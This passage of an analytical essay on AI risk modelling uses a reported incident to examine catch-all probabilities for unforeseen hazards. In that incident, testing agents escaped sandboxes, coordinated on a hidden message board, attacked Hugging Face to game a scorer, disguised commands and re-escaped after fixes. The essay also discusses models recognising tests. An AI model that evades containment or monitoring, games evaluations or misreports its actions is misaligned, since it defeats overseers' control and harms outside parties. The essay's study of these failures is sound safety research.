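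The agency could use its own record to estimate roughly how much expected loss it has yet to identify. Suppose its first five rounds add £100 million, £60 million, £36 million, £22 million and £13 million to the expected yearly loss. Each round adds about 60% as much as the one before. If that pattern continued for ever, all later rounds together would add roughly £20 million, which the agency could report on a separate line. Carpenter and colleagues do not propose this, and treat the size of the unimagined part as fixed outside their model.

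Such an extrapolation would cover only the hazards this team would eventually think of. Carpenter and colleagues warn that scenario writers tend to favour events like those they already know or those their own field understands best. They recommend using varied teams and auditing how they choose scenarios. Without such checks, a falling yield might mean that the writers have run out of ideas while many hazards remain.

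AI could also increase the risk from catastrophes nobody has imagined. New systems may bring new kinds of catastrophe, and an AI system with harmful aims might study what people have prepared for and do something else. Imagining an attack would then shift probability from that attack to unimagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although secrecy makes it harder for experts to share and improve them. They conclude that their process can reduce the number of unimagined catastrophes but cannot eliminate "deep ambiguity", the condition of not knowing all the events that need probabilities.

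### Tools from other industries

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, reviewed methods in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The review defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe they are. It finds that most published work on AI does only one of the two. Developers usually measure what their models can do, but a test score is only an input to a risk model. It might show that a model can help someone write malicious software, but not how many people would try or how much damage they would do.

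Touzet and colleagues show how engineers' standard techniques could be adapted to AI. These generally begin with something an analyst has already named. Their example fault tree starts with an AI disinformation campaign destabilising an election, and the analyst works backwards to causes such as convincing fake videos and a failure to detect them. This may reveal an overlooked route to a known harm, but not a harm that nobody has named. Their event tree also starts with a named event, the release of a model that is very good at phishing.

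Another technique, system-theoretic process analysis, examines how the parts of a system control one another and can find hazards that arise even when no component has broken. In the review's example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions, and the human override comes too late. However, none of these examples includes a branch for unknown causes like the one Everett and Dezfuli add to their fault trees.

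Touzet and colleagues also recommend stating uncertainty openly. One way to do so is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with values drawn from a range for each uncertain quantity and produces a spread of possible losses. Every run uses the same scenarios, so the spread leaves out losses from any hazard that nobody has listed, although readers might assume it allows for surprises.

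Fixed requirements offer another kind of protection. The review finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such a guarantee can protect people from accidents whose causes nobody listed, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst AI risks, but note that nobody understands the inner workings of current models well enough to provide them. They call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove.

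They also sketch a system of regulation in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. If the developer's total covers only listed scenarios, the lack of a catch-all could determine whether it falls below the limit, just as it could determine whether the nuclear plant gets its licence.

### Rules that name their risks

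The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to model "systemic" risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. The Code names some of these risks and expects developers to look for others. This search can add hazards that a fixed list would omit. But the developer still has to judge how much the search has missed, and a regulator who sees only the resulting list can't tell whether it is short because the model is safe or because the search was brief.

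Developers' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify what the company will do when a model crosses one. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise this approach because broad, predefined categories make it hard to detect unexpected risks. They add that tests can show only a model's minimum level of ability, because testers may not have brought out everything it can do. A hazard outside every category has no threshold, so it may not trigger any response. These criticisms concern frameworks from 2023 and 2024, and some may no longer apply. Anthropic, for example, comprehensively rewrote its policy, with the new version taking effect in February 2026.

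A developer could publish how many incidents in the past year fell outside all of its categories. A high number would be evidence that the categories leave out a lot, though it would not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

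## Which assumptions behind a catch-all fail for advanced AI systems?

The plant's analysts could defend their 0.002 if they had the pooled record of 50 similar plants. An AI developer might copy their table, replacing the listed hazards with its own and keeping 0.002 in the bottom row for everything else. But the plant's number relied on facts about power plants that engineers rarely need to state, such as that pumps do not look for new ways to fail and that they run the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A well-documented incident in July 2026 helps show how far such assumptions hold for AI.

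### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as "agents", each working through a long task on its own with tools such as a command line. Each agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got round these controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

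OpenAI then let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that could not be solved as set and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some details may change, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

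### Had anyone imagined it?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". California's attorney general, who sued the company in November 2026, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Each side has an interest in its description, and both wrote after the event, when it is easy to see which warnings mattered. A fairer test of whether the attack was foreseeable would use only what people had written before July.

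By that test, the general hazard was already on a list. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). OpenAI's sandbox also had controls against unauthorised network traffic, which few engineers would build unless they thought such traffic possible. An analyst writing a risk table that April could easily have included the row "agents escape from a test environment".

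The analyst would probably have pictured one agent escaping, or a few. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. Touzet and colleagues warned in 2025 that observing AI systems in the laboratory would not settle how they interact with one another, but this warning was too general for anyone to estimate the probability of a specific scenario. The incident therefore looks like a listed hazard in a form that nobody had modelled, much like the loss of cooling at Fukushima.

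An analyst should count the July incident against the "escape" row, whose estimated probability or damage was too low, rather than against the catch-all. A larger catch-all would have raised the total, but it would not have prompted anyone to check whether the agents could reach one another.

Behaviour that is rare for any one agent also becomes likely when enough agents are running. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents were therefore common.

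Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem beforehand. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. A hazard can be unforeseen for some people and not for others, and by June this one was unforeseen for the leaders but not for the responders. A catch-all set by the leaders would have included a hazard that their own colleagues could have described.

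### A record from an older system

Analysts can use past incidents to estimate next year's risk only if next year's system is like the ones in the record. Suppose a developer has tested five successive models equally often, and the share of tests that ended in an incident that fit none of the developer's categories was 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The pooled rate is 0.31%. If the doubling continues, the sixth model's rate will be 1.6%, about five times the pooled rate. An analyst who notices the trend can extrapolate it, but must then assume that the incidents will stay as mild as before.

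Past incidents may be a poor guide to how far an analyst can trust an AI agent's transcripts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects cases in which agents knowingly exceeded their instructions or hid what they had done. Before July, it listed 25 cases in which agents did both, but none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. In about 7% of the July transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made it look in places as though they were running one command when they were running another. These incidents were all small-scale, but an analyst who relied on the earlier list would have trusted the transcripts too much.

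Incidents can also change an AI system. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the July prototype, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. The prototype had been learning while the earlier message board was available, so the near misses in May may have helped cause the July attack. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts and found it more willing to break rules in new simulations. At a power plant, a near miss does not normally make the next accident more likely and usually makes the staff more careful.

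The best reply is that engineers face changing systems too, as NASA did when it altered how it applied the Shuttle's foam. A developer can do better than NASA by freezing a model after training, so that every copy is identical and experience with the model is evidence about all of them. But people will connect the model to new tools and run it alongside other agents, and the developer will have to start a new record with the next release. Engineers can use the Shuttle and rocket ratios to set a catch-all for a new design, but AI does not yet have a comparable set of cases.

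### A system that looks for another way

When engineers close off a route to an accident at a plant, they can normally subtract its probability from the total. This subtraction is less reliable for an AI system that searches for routes, because the system may find another one.

Suppose a sandbox has 100 possible weak points, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open. A stray fault that hits one point at random gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries every point gets through if any is open, which has probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If engineers then permanently close 50 of the points, they halve the risk from the stray fault but reduce the risk from the agent only to about 40%. Most of the remaining risk from the agent may also lie in weak points the engineers never thought of, because they could not close those.

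The events of early July followed this pattern. After the outage, OpenAI blocked the route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents created a new board by a different method and regained access to the internet.

Burglars and saboteurs also search for unguarded routes, and nuclear regulators have to plan for sabotage. How hard an AI agent searches depends partly on conditions that developers can change. OpenAI blames the July behaviour partly on very hard tasks that offered no safe way to give up. According to Financiarul, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors noted that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software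 used with its public chatbot, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

This reply is strong for known conditions of that kind. Developers who know that impossible tasks lead agents to search in dangerous ways can remove those tasks or reward agents for stopping. But the catch-all is supposed to cover conditions that nobody has recognised yet.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

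Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running it on a test bench. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why similar tests of AI models may not predict how often the models fail in use. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, and attackers may search harder than the testers did. A capable system may also avoid harmful behaviour when it suspects that it is in training.

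Models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell evaluations from ordinary use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they recognise a test.

Suppose that a model causes a certain kind of harm in one use out of 1,000, and that testers run it 5,000 times without seeing any. If tests were like ordinary use, they would see no harm only 0.7% of the time, so they would reasonably conclude that the true rate is lower. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only 500 tests are informative. The chance of seeing no harm is then 61%, and the testers learn very little from the clean result. They could correct for this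 if they knew what share of tests the model recognises, but that share is hard to measure.

The July agents knew that they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. Some read the published paper and code for the test and tried to work out how it would score them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Many had already obtained the correct answers illegitimately, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check. So a model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. It may concentrate on the scoring, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model would behave with a customer.

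Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, so their behaviour is not a reliable estimate of the public chatbot's. The more than 100-fold reduction suggests how large the difference could be, but OpenAI measured it in another test, which the model may also have recognised as a test.

The Alignment Research Center proposes getting round this problem by estimating the probability of harmful behaviour from a model's internal structure. A system that only pretends to be harmless will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. If this worked, researchers could detect the small chance of such a mistake without having to catch the system making one. In the centre's experiments, however, the new methods had not beaten a standard technique that samples unusual inputs more heavily and then corrects for doing so.

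The July incident also showed that a test can itself become an accident. A risk assessment that begins when a product goes on sale would have left out the whole incident. Nuclear engineers learned the same lesson from Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test of its safety equipment.

### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Developers usually protect a system with several safeguards. Analysts who multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities will underestimate the chance of total failure if a single event can disable all of them. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If an event with a probability of one in 1,000 would disable all three, the chance of total failure is about one in 1,000. A catch-all of 0.002 for unknown causes would seem more than generous compared with one in a million, but it is only twice one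 in 1,000.

The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a model to be active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. But if one unusual input activates all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100.

In July, a single software service weakened two barriers that were meant to be separate. OpenAI provided it so that agents could install the programs they needed, but agents used it to reach one another and the internet. OpenAI's report recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls and warns that no single control is fully reliable.

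Monitoring can fail along with the system it monitors. Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and a monitor trained on similar data may overlook the same things as the model it monitors. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts. This is encouraging, but by then the company knew which behaviour it wanted the reviewer to catch.

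An alarm is also useless if no one acts on it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a later incident alleged in California's complaint. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

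The assumption that failures are independent is also the one that has most clearly proved wrong for reactors, at both Browns Ferry and Fukushima. Nuclear analysts now use operating records to estimate the chance of failures with a shared cause. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates of AI risk for often overlooking dependencies, and recommend tools such as copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. These tools can represent a shared weakness once someone suspects it, but estimating its size requires data on joint failures.

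### How large a loss could be

A nuclear plant's stock of radioactive material sets a rough upper limit on the loss from an unlisted accident. Touzet and colleagues warn that AI risks have "heavy tails", meaning that extreme losses are much more common than under a bell curve.

In a standard model of heavy tails, the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. If the smallest loss is $m$, the average is

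$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,m \quad \text{for } \alpha > 1$$

and it is infinite if $\alpha$ is 1 or less. With a smallest loss of £1 million, the average is £3 million if $\alpha$ is 1.5 but £11 million if $\alpha$ is 1.1. An estimate of 1.5 from 25 recorded losses has a standard error of about 0.3, so the record could not reliably distinguish between the two. It would be even less use if the worst accidents came from a new system that had contributed none of the 25.

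Real losses are finite because people can lose at most everything they value, but that limit is too high to help anyone choose between two designs.

Developers can reply that a system can do only as much damage as its connections allow. For example, an AI model with no internet access and no control of machinery cannot attack a power grid. But this reply is weak when software enforces the isolation, as the July incident shows. The amount of fuel limits the damage at the reactor, and no fault in the cooling system can add fuel, whereas OpenAI relied on a sandbox that failed. A machine with no physical connection to any network offers a much firmer limit, although people still read its output and carry results out of the room. It is also less useful because some tasks need outside software, which is why OpenAI had given its sandboxes a shared service.

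The damage in July was modest compared with that of a reactor accident. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and IBTimes UK says the only customer content the attackers accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. But the damage depended on what the agents were looking for, so it gives little guidance about the largest loss a similar incident could cause.

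### What a more capable system might do

The plant's analysts defined an unlisted accident by its result, and this can work for AI too. A beginner playing a chess champion can predict that she will lose without being able to predict the champion's moves. Similarly, an analyst may be able to give a sensible probability that a more capable system would get out of a sandbox without being able to say how.

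The chess player's confidence comes from the champion's record and from knowing that the champion wants to win. Analysts of a future AI system do not know whether it will try to escape, and they have no results from systems of its ability. The probability of escape is close to 1 if they assume that the system will try and is far better at escaping than they are at containing it, but it may be negligible if they assume that the system won't try. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the system will try, which analysts cannot learn from a description of its capabilities.

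Analysts must also be able to recognise the harmful outcome. The Alignment Research Center's method needs a "catastrophe detector", a program that judges whether an action would cause large-scale harm. The centre says nobody currently knows how to build one that catches every kind of catastrophe and still allows the system to be useful. Nuclear plants have instruments designed to detect a core melt, but the people who approve a flawed engineering plan might not see the harm it causes.

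OpenAI was slow to decide what kind of incident had happened in July, even though the result was an ordinary break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw it mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using strategies their developers did not want. This classification affects which row of a risk table the incident belongs in and what evidence should change that row. A security team might count software flaws, while a team worried about the models' behaviour would count attempts to exploit those flaws, including failed ones.

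Early industrialists could not have described climate change either, so this difficulty is older than AI. It is more serious for AI if the more capable system arrives within months and people have to decide in advance how widely to release it.

### A Bayesian guarantee and its missing theory

Some researchers hope to avoid lists of accidents by having a computer reason about every plausible theory of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a "guardrail" of this kind, which estimates the probability of harm before an AI system acts and blocks the action if the probability is too high. But different theories give different estimates, and nobody knows which theory is true.

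They propose consulting every theory that remains plausible and using the most pessimistic one. Suppose the true theory's prior probability $w$ (its probability before any data) is above zero. Then for any small positive number $\delta$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta w$, however much data arrives. It would fall below that level only if the data were more than $1/\delta$ times as probable under the average of all the theories, weighted by their prior probabilities, as under the true one. If the data come from the true theory, the probability of this ever happening is at most $\delta$.

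The guardrail can therefore ignore every theory whose posterior probability is below $\delta w$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the truth is among those that are left, so for any action $a$

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau:\; P(\tau \mid D)\, \ge\, \delta w} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)$$

This result holds even if the observations depend on one another and on what the AI system does, and even if nobody has identified the true theory. But it assumes that $w$ is positive, which is a form of the regularity principle applied to the truth.

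The size of $w$ also matters. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 0.01, the guardrail has to check every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.0005. There can be at most 2,000 of these, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If $w$ is one in a billion, up to 20 billion theories could qualify. For almost any action, at least one of them will probably predict harm, which would make the guardrail safe but useless. If the true theory is not on the list, $w$ is zero and the guarantee disappears. An action could then be harmful even if every listed theory predicts that it is harmless. The user also has to choose a threshold without knowing $w$.

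The events of July suggest how this could happen. A guardrail's theories might all have assumed that the agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. If the theories disagreed about how strong the sandboxes were, the guardrail would have seemed to allow for uncertainty, but none of them would have predicted what 1,200 cooperating agents could do.

Defenders can answer that a theory that misdescribes the software would protect people just as well if it got the probability of harm about right, but Bayesian updating may not favour such a theory. It favours the theories that best predict the data as a whole, and almost all the data come from uneventful days. Two theories that predict those days equally well may give very different probabilities for a rare disaster, and the data will not show which is right.

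In 2025, Bengio and a larger group of co-authors took the idea further with a proposed "Scientist AI", which would both generate theories to explain the data and weigh them. Generating theories makes it more likely, but not certain, that the list will include something close to the truth. It also makes the list grow over time, and Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that a growing list can repeatedly mislead a Bayesian even after the true hypothesis has been added. An older approach, infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption that the truth is on the list. Each hypothesis can describe only part of the world and leave the rest open, and the system prepares for the worst case consistent with that description. The truth then has to agree with one of these partial descriptions, which is easier than matching a complete theory. But the worst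 case among everything a description leaves open may be so bad that no action looks acceptable.

### Evidence that developers can still collect

Experience with AI still has some value. A developer can release a model to a few users first, watch what happens and extend access in stages. If a hazard appears in ordinary use, staged release limits the number of people exposed to it and produces evidence about the exact system that everyone else will get.

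Small trials are poor at finding hazards that become more likely as the number of agents grows. Suppose that each agent has one chance in 10,000 of discovering how to contact the others. A trial with 100 agents would reveal the problem about 1% of the time, while a run of 20,000 would trigger it about 86% of the time. An analyst who set the catch-all from the small trial would be relying on a hazard rate that applied only to small groups. Developers can partly correct for this by increasing the number of agents in stages too, in an environment more firmly isolated than OpenAI's.

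AI can also help to search for hazards. OpenAI has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, and it recommends that organisations have AI agents constantly try to break the organisations' security rules. This is useful for a sandbox with many weak points, because AI can check far more of them than people can. If the search finds fewer new kinds of weakness each month, that is some reason to lower the catch-all for the system. But the search only covers what somebody has defined as a failure. Before July, for example, a search for ways out of a single sandbox might never have reported that agents could leave notes for one another.

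Near misses may be the most useful source, because they reveal hazards before a serious accident. The notes and unauthorised internet access in May were near misses, and would have changed the risk estimate if the right people had understood them. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish which safeguards were active, whether separate copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. The answers would help analysts decide whether an incident falls under a listed hazard or a new one.

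Outsiders do not yet agree on the number of incidents. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents, while NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had privately admitted to more than 80 during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegation is unproven, and the 80 need not all have been successful attacks. But an analyst using the public count would have had about a third of the alleged total, and could not have known how many of the missing incidents were of a new kind.

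## How should one decide when the list of hazards is known to be incomplete?

The plant's analysts may never find a defensible figure for the catch-all, but the regulator still has to decide, and she can make some decisions without one.

### When the catch-all cancels

Suppose that a company will build one of two plants, which cost the same and produce the same electricity. One is a copy of the invented plant, whose listed hazards have an expected loss of £3.6 million a year. The other is a new design that halves the probability of the pipe accident, from 0.004 to 0.002, and so lowers the listed loss to £2.6 million. Let $p_F$ and $x_F$ be the familiar plant's catch-all probability and the average loss from an unlisted accident there, and $p_N$ and $x_N$ the same quantities for the new plant. The new plant has the lower total expected loss if

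$$p_N x_N - p_F x_F < \text{£1 million}$$

The catch-alls can change the choice only if they differ between the two plants. If both plants have the same catch-all probability and the same average loss, the left-hand side is zero and the new plant is better, whether the shared probability is 0.002, 0.2 or unknown.

How large the difference must be depends on how bad unlisted accidents are. The table assumes that they are equally bad at both plants.

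| Average loss from an unlisted accident | Extra catch-all probability at which the choice changes | New plant's catch-all at that point, if the familiar plant's is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| £10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| £100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.00201 |

On the first line, the familiar plant becomes the better choice once the new one is 50% more likely to have an unlisted accident. On the last line, it becomes the better choice once the new one is half a percent more likely to have one, and nobody could claim to know that two catch-all probabilities are that close. A difference in losses can also bring the choice to the balance point, even if the probability is 0.002 at both plants. This happens if the average loss is £1.5 billion at the new plant and £1 billion at the familiar one.

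Kaplan and Garrick said that incompleteness affects every option, which assumes that it roughly cancels out when options are compared. The record of rockets and spacecraft suggests that it affects new designs more. Even for a new system that uses familiar technology, NASA's guidelines put the unforeseen risk at about the same level as the known risk, which would make the new plant's catch-all 0.006. If unlisted accidents cost £1 billion each, the new plant's total expected loss is then £8.6 million a year, compared with £5.6 million for the familiar plant.

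Engineers can sometimes limit a change to a plant so that its effect on risk doesn't depend on a hazard the risk model omits. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant owner whose risk model leaves out fire. The owner can restrict a proposed change so that it doesn't touch any equipment that protects against fire. The fire risk, whatever it is, then stays the same. This works only for known omissions, because nobody can identify the equipment that protects against an unimagined hazard. However, a small change to an old plant is less likely to affect that equipment than a completely new design is.

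Cancellation also doesn't help when the regulator compares one plant with a fixed limit, such as 0.009, because there is no second catch-all to subtract. But if the people who set the limit expected applicants to report only listed hazards, they may have set it low enough to allow for unlisted ones. Adding a catch-all to the plant's total would then allow for them twice.

### Reporting only the listed hazards

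Analysts could report 0.008 as "the yearly probability of a serious accident from a pipe break, fire or flood" and give no number for other causes. This applies Lindley's approach from the 1962 discussion to a power plant. Every published figure would then be based on records and tests, and readers who disagree about unknown hazards could at least start from the same number. They would need no other number if the catch-all cancels out.

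If the risk from unlisted hazards differs between the two plants, somebody has to judge the difference. A report that is conditional on the listed hazards leaves this to the regulator, who probably knows less about the plant than the analysts do. Her decision implies a judgement even if she doesn't state one. If she approves the new plant because it saves £1 million a year on listed hazards, she is acting as if the extra cost of its unlisted accidents, compared with the familiar plant's, will be less than £1 million a year.

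Analysts can make the regulator's task easier by reporting the point at which the choice changes. They could write that the new design is better unless its unlisted accidents cost at least £1 million a year more than the alternative's. They then don't have to commit to a probability for the catch-all, and she knows exactly what she has to judge. Deciding whether a quantity is above or below a threshold is often easier than estimating it. If each accident would cost £1 billion, the threshold is an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, and she could reasonably use the rocket record to conclude that a new design is above it. If each would cost £100 billion, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and she would have little idea whether the plant was above or below it.

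### A range of probabilities and a cautious rule

Analysts can also use an imprecise probability, which is a range of values rather than a single value. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all was also a set of probability assignments, but they used it for learning from data. A range doesn't determine which option to choose, so the regulator also needs a rule for comparing options whose probabilities are ranges.

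For example, the analysts might put the catch-all between 0.001 and 0.003 for the familiar plant and between 0.001 and 0.010 for the new one, with an average loss of £1 billion for both. The total expected loss is then between £4.6 million and £6.6 million a year for the familiar plant, and between £3.6 million and £12.6 million for the new one. A regulator who compares the worst cases will choose the familiar plant. A less cautious regulator might give the worst case a weight of $w$ and the best case a weight of $1-w$. The plants are then equally good when

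$$4.6 + 2w = 3.6 + 9w$$

so she will choose the familiar plant if $w$ is more than one seventh.

The wider range for the new plant is a natural way to express that engineers have less experience with it. A regulator also has good reason to be cautious, because many of the people an accident would harm have no say in the company's choice and get none of its profits.

However, the ends of a range need support just as a single number does, and the worst-case rule depends entirely on the upper end. It favors the familiar plant only because the new plant's upper end is above 0.004. An analyst who can't explain why the catch-all is 0.002 instead of 0.02 will probably struggle to explain why its upper end is 0.010 instead of 0.004. She might widen both ranges until she is certain that they contain the truth, but both upper ends would then approach 1. The worst cases would differ only in the plants'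 listed hazards, and the rule would favor the new plant. An analyst who knew nothing about unlisted accidents would therefore choose as if she knew that the two plants were equally prone to them.

Two plants' ranges of expected loss can also overlap when one plant is better at every value of the catch-all probability. Suppose that probability is somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.010 for both plants. The familiar plant's expected loss is then between £4.1 million and £13.6 million, and the new plant's is between £3.1 million and £12.6 million. These ranges overlap almost completely, but if both plants must have the same catch-all probability, the new plant's expected loss is £1 million lower at every value in the range. The regulator should compare the plants value by value in that case, but not if one catch-all probability could be high while the other is low. To know which case applies, she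 has to know something about what the two plants' unlisted hazards have in common.

### Expecting worse surprises from some options

Karni and Vierø, who proposed reverse Bayesianism, extended their theory in 2017 to people with "awareness of unawareness", who know that something may happen that they cannot describe. Vierø (2022) explains in *Lost in objective translation* that the 2017 model treats all unlisted consequences as a single one, $x$, meaning "none of the above". A person gives $x$ a low utility if she dreads the unknown and a high one if she looks forward to it. She can then maximise expected utility in the usual way.

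In that model, $x$ has the same utility whatever the person does. If a regulator thought the two plants had the same chance of an unlisted consequence, the catch-alls would therefore cancel when she compared them. Vierø's later model lets the utility of $x$ depend on the action, because people often expect better surprises from some actions than from others. She points out that someone might expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare.

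Her main example is a person deciding whether to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The known consequences are "healthy" and "sick". With $x$ added, each of the two actions has three possible consequences, so there are 3² = 9 ways things could turn out. If the person distinguishes a good unknown side effect from a bad one, each action has four possible consequences and there are 4² = 16 ways. Someone who fears unknown side effects can then assign more probability to the ways in which the vaccine has a bad one. Unknown side effects can also be good. Researchers were testing sildenafil for another condition when they discovered the effect that led to its sale as Viagra.

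The finer description makes the person's choices harder for an observer to interpret. Two people can bet on whether something outside the list will happen, because they can check afterwards, but they can't bet on whether it will be as bad as she expected, because only she knows what she expected and how she feels about the result. An observer who uses a single $x$ may therefore judge a sensible regulator inconsistent when she prefers the familiar plant only because she expects worse surprises from the new one. Vierø works out when an observer can describe such a person as maximising expected utility over events that outsiders can verify.

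As advice, this approach is weak because it represents attitudes without assessing them. It fits equally well a person who refuses a vaccine because of a rumour and one who refuses it because she has studied similar vaccines. Siu (2020), in *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC*, warns against both exaggerating the gaps in a risk model, which he calls "fear of the dark", and forgetting them because they are out of sight. Vierø's model can represent a regulator who makes either mistake, but she can't use it to detect the mistake. People may follow their own attitudes when they alone bear the consequences, but a regulator owes the public reasons it can examine.

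Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest where such reasons could come from. Their example is someone deciding whether to become a parent, who knows that she can't yet imagine some of what matters about it. They advise her to ask how she would value the outcomes if she were aware of more but otherwise unchanged. They call the underlying principle Awareness Reflection. It leads to a simple formula if she is sure that her awareness will grow without any other change in her, expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same, and doesn't mind which values she ends up with. The value she now gives to the outcome of option $f$ in event $E$ should then be the average of the values she might give it later:

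$$v(f(E)) = \sum_k P(v_k^+)\,v_k^+(f(E))$$

Here each $v_k^+$ is a set of values that she might have once she is aware of more, and $E$ can be the catch-all.

A regulator could reason similarly about losses. She might think there is an 80% chance that engineers with 30 years' experience of the new design would put the average loss from its unlisted accidents at £1 billion, and a 20% chance that they would put it at £6 billion. She should then use £2 billion for now. If the catch-all is 0.002 for both plants and the average loss is £1 billion for the familiar one, the expected loss from unlisted accidents is £2 million a year higher at the new plant, which outweighs its saving on pipes. Her 20% is an improvement on a bare feeling of unease because other people can dispute it. But the principle only requires her present values to agree with the ones she predicts, and her predictions may be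 poor. Steele and Stefánsson also concede that the principle may rarely apply, because a person must already have the possible future values in mind.

### Setting unawareness aside

Some people would ignore unknown possibilities altogether. The argument for this comes from a debate in ethics about impartial consequentialism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone, however distant in space or time. Critics say that nobody is aware of most of these effects, so a consequentialist has no good reason to prefer any action to any other. The pragmatic response is to ignore this problem. If the critics are right, ignoring it loses nothing, because no choice would be better supported than another. If they are wrong, people who ignore it can still choose well.

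The critics have two replies. First, people have reasons that don't depend on distant effects, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate. Those reasons can settle a choice when consequences can't, so a person who ignores unawareness may wrongly override them. Second, it is unclear what ignoring unawareness would involve. A donor might count only well-measured effects, such as the lives that malaria nets save, or she might try to weigh every speculative argument she can think of.

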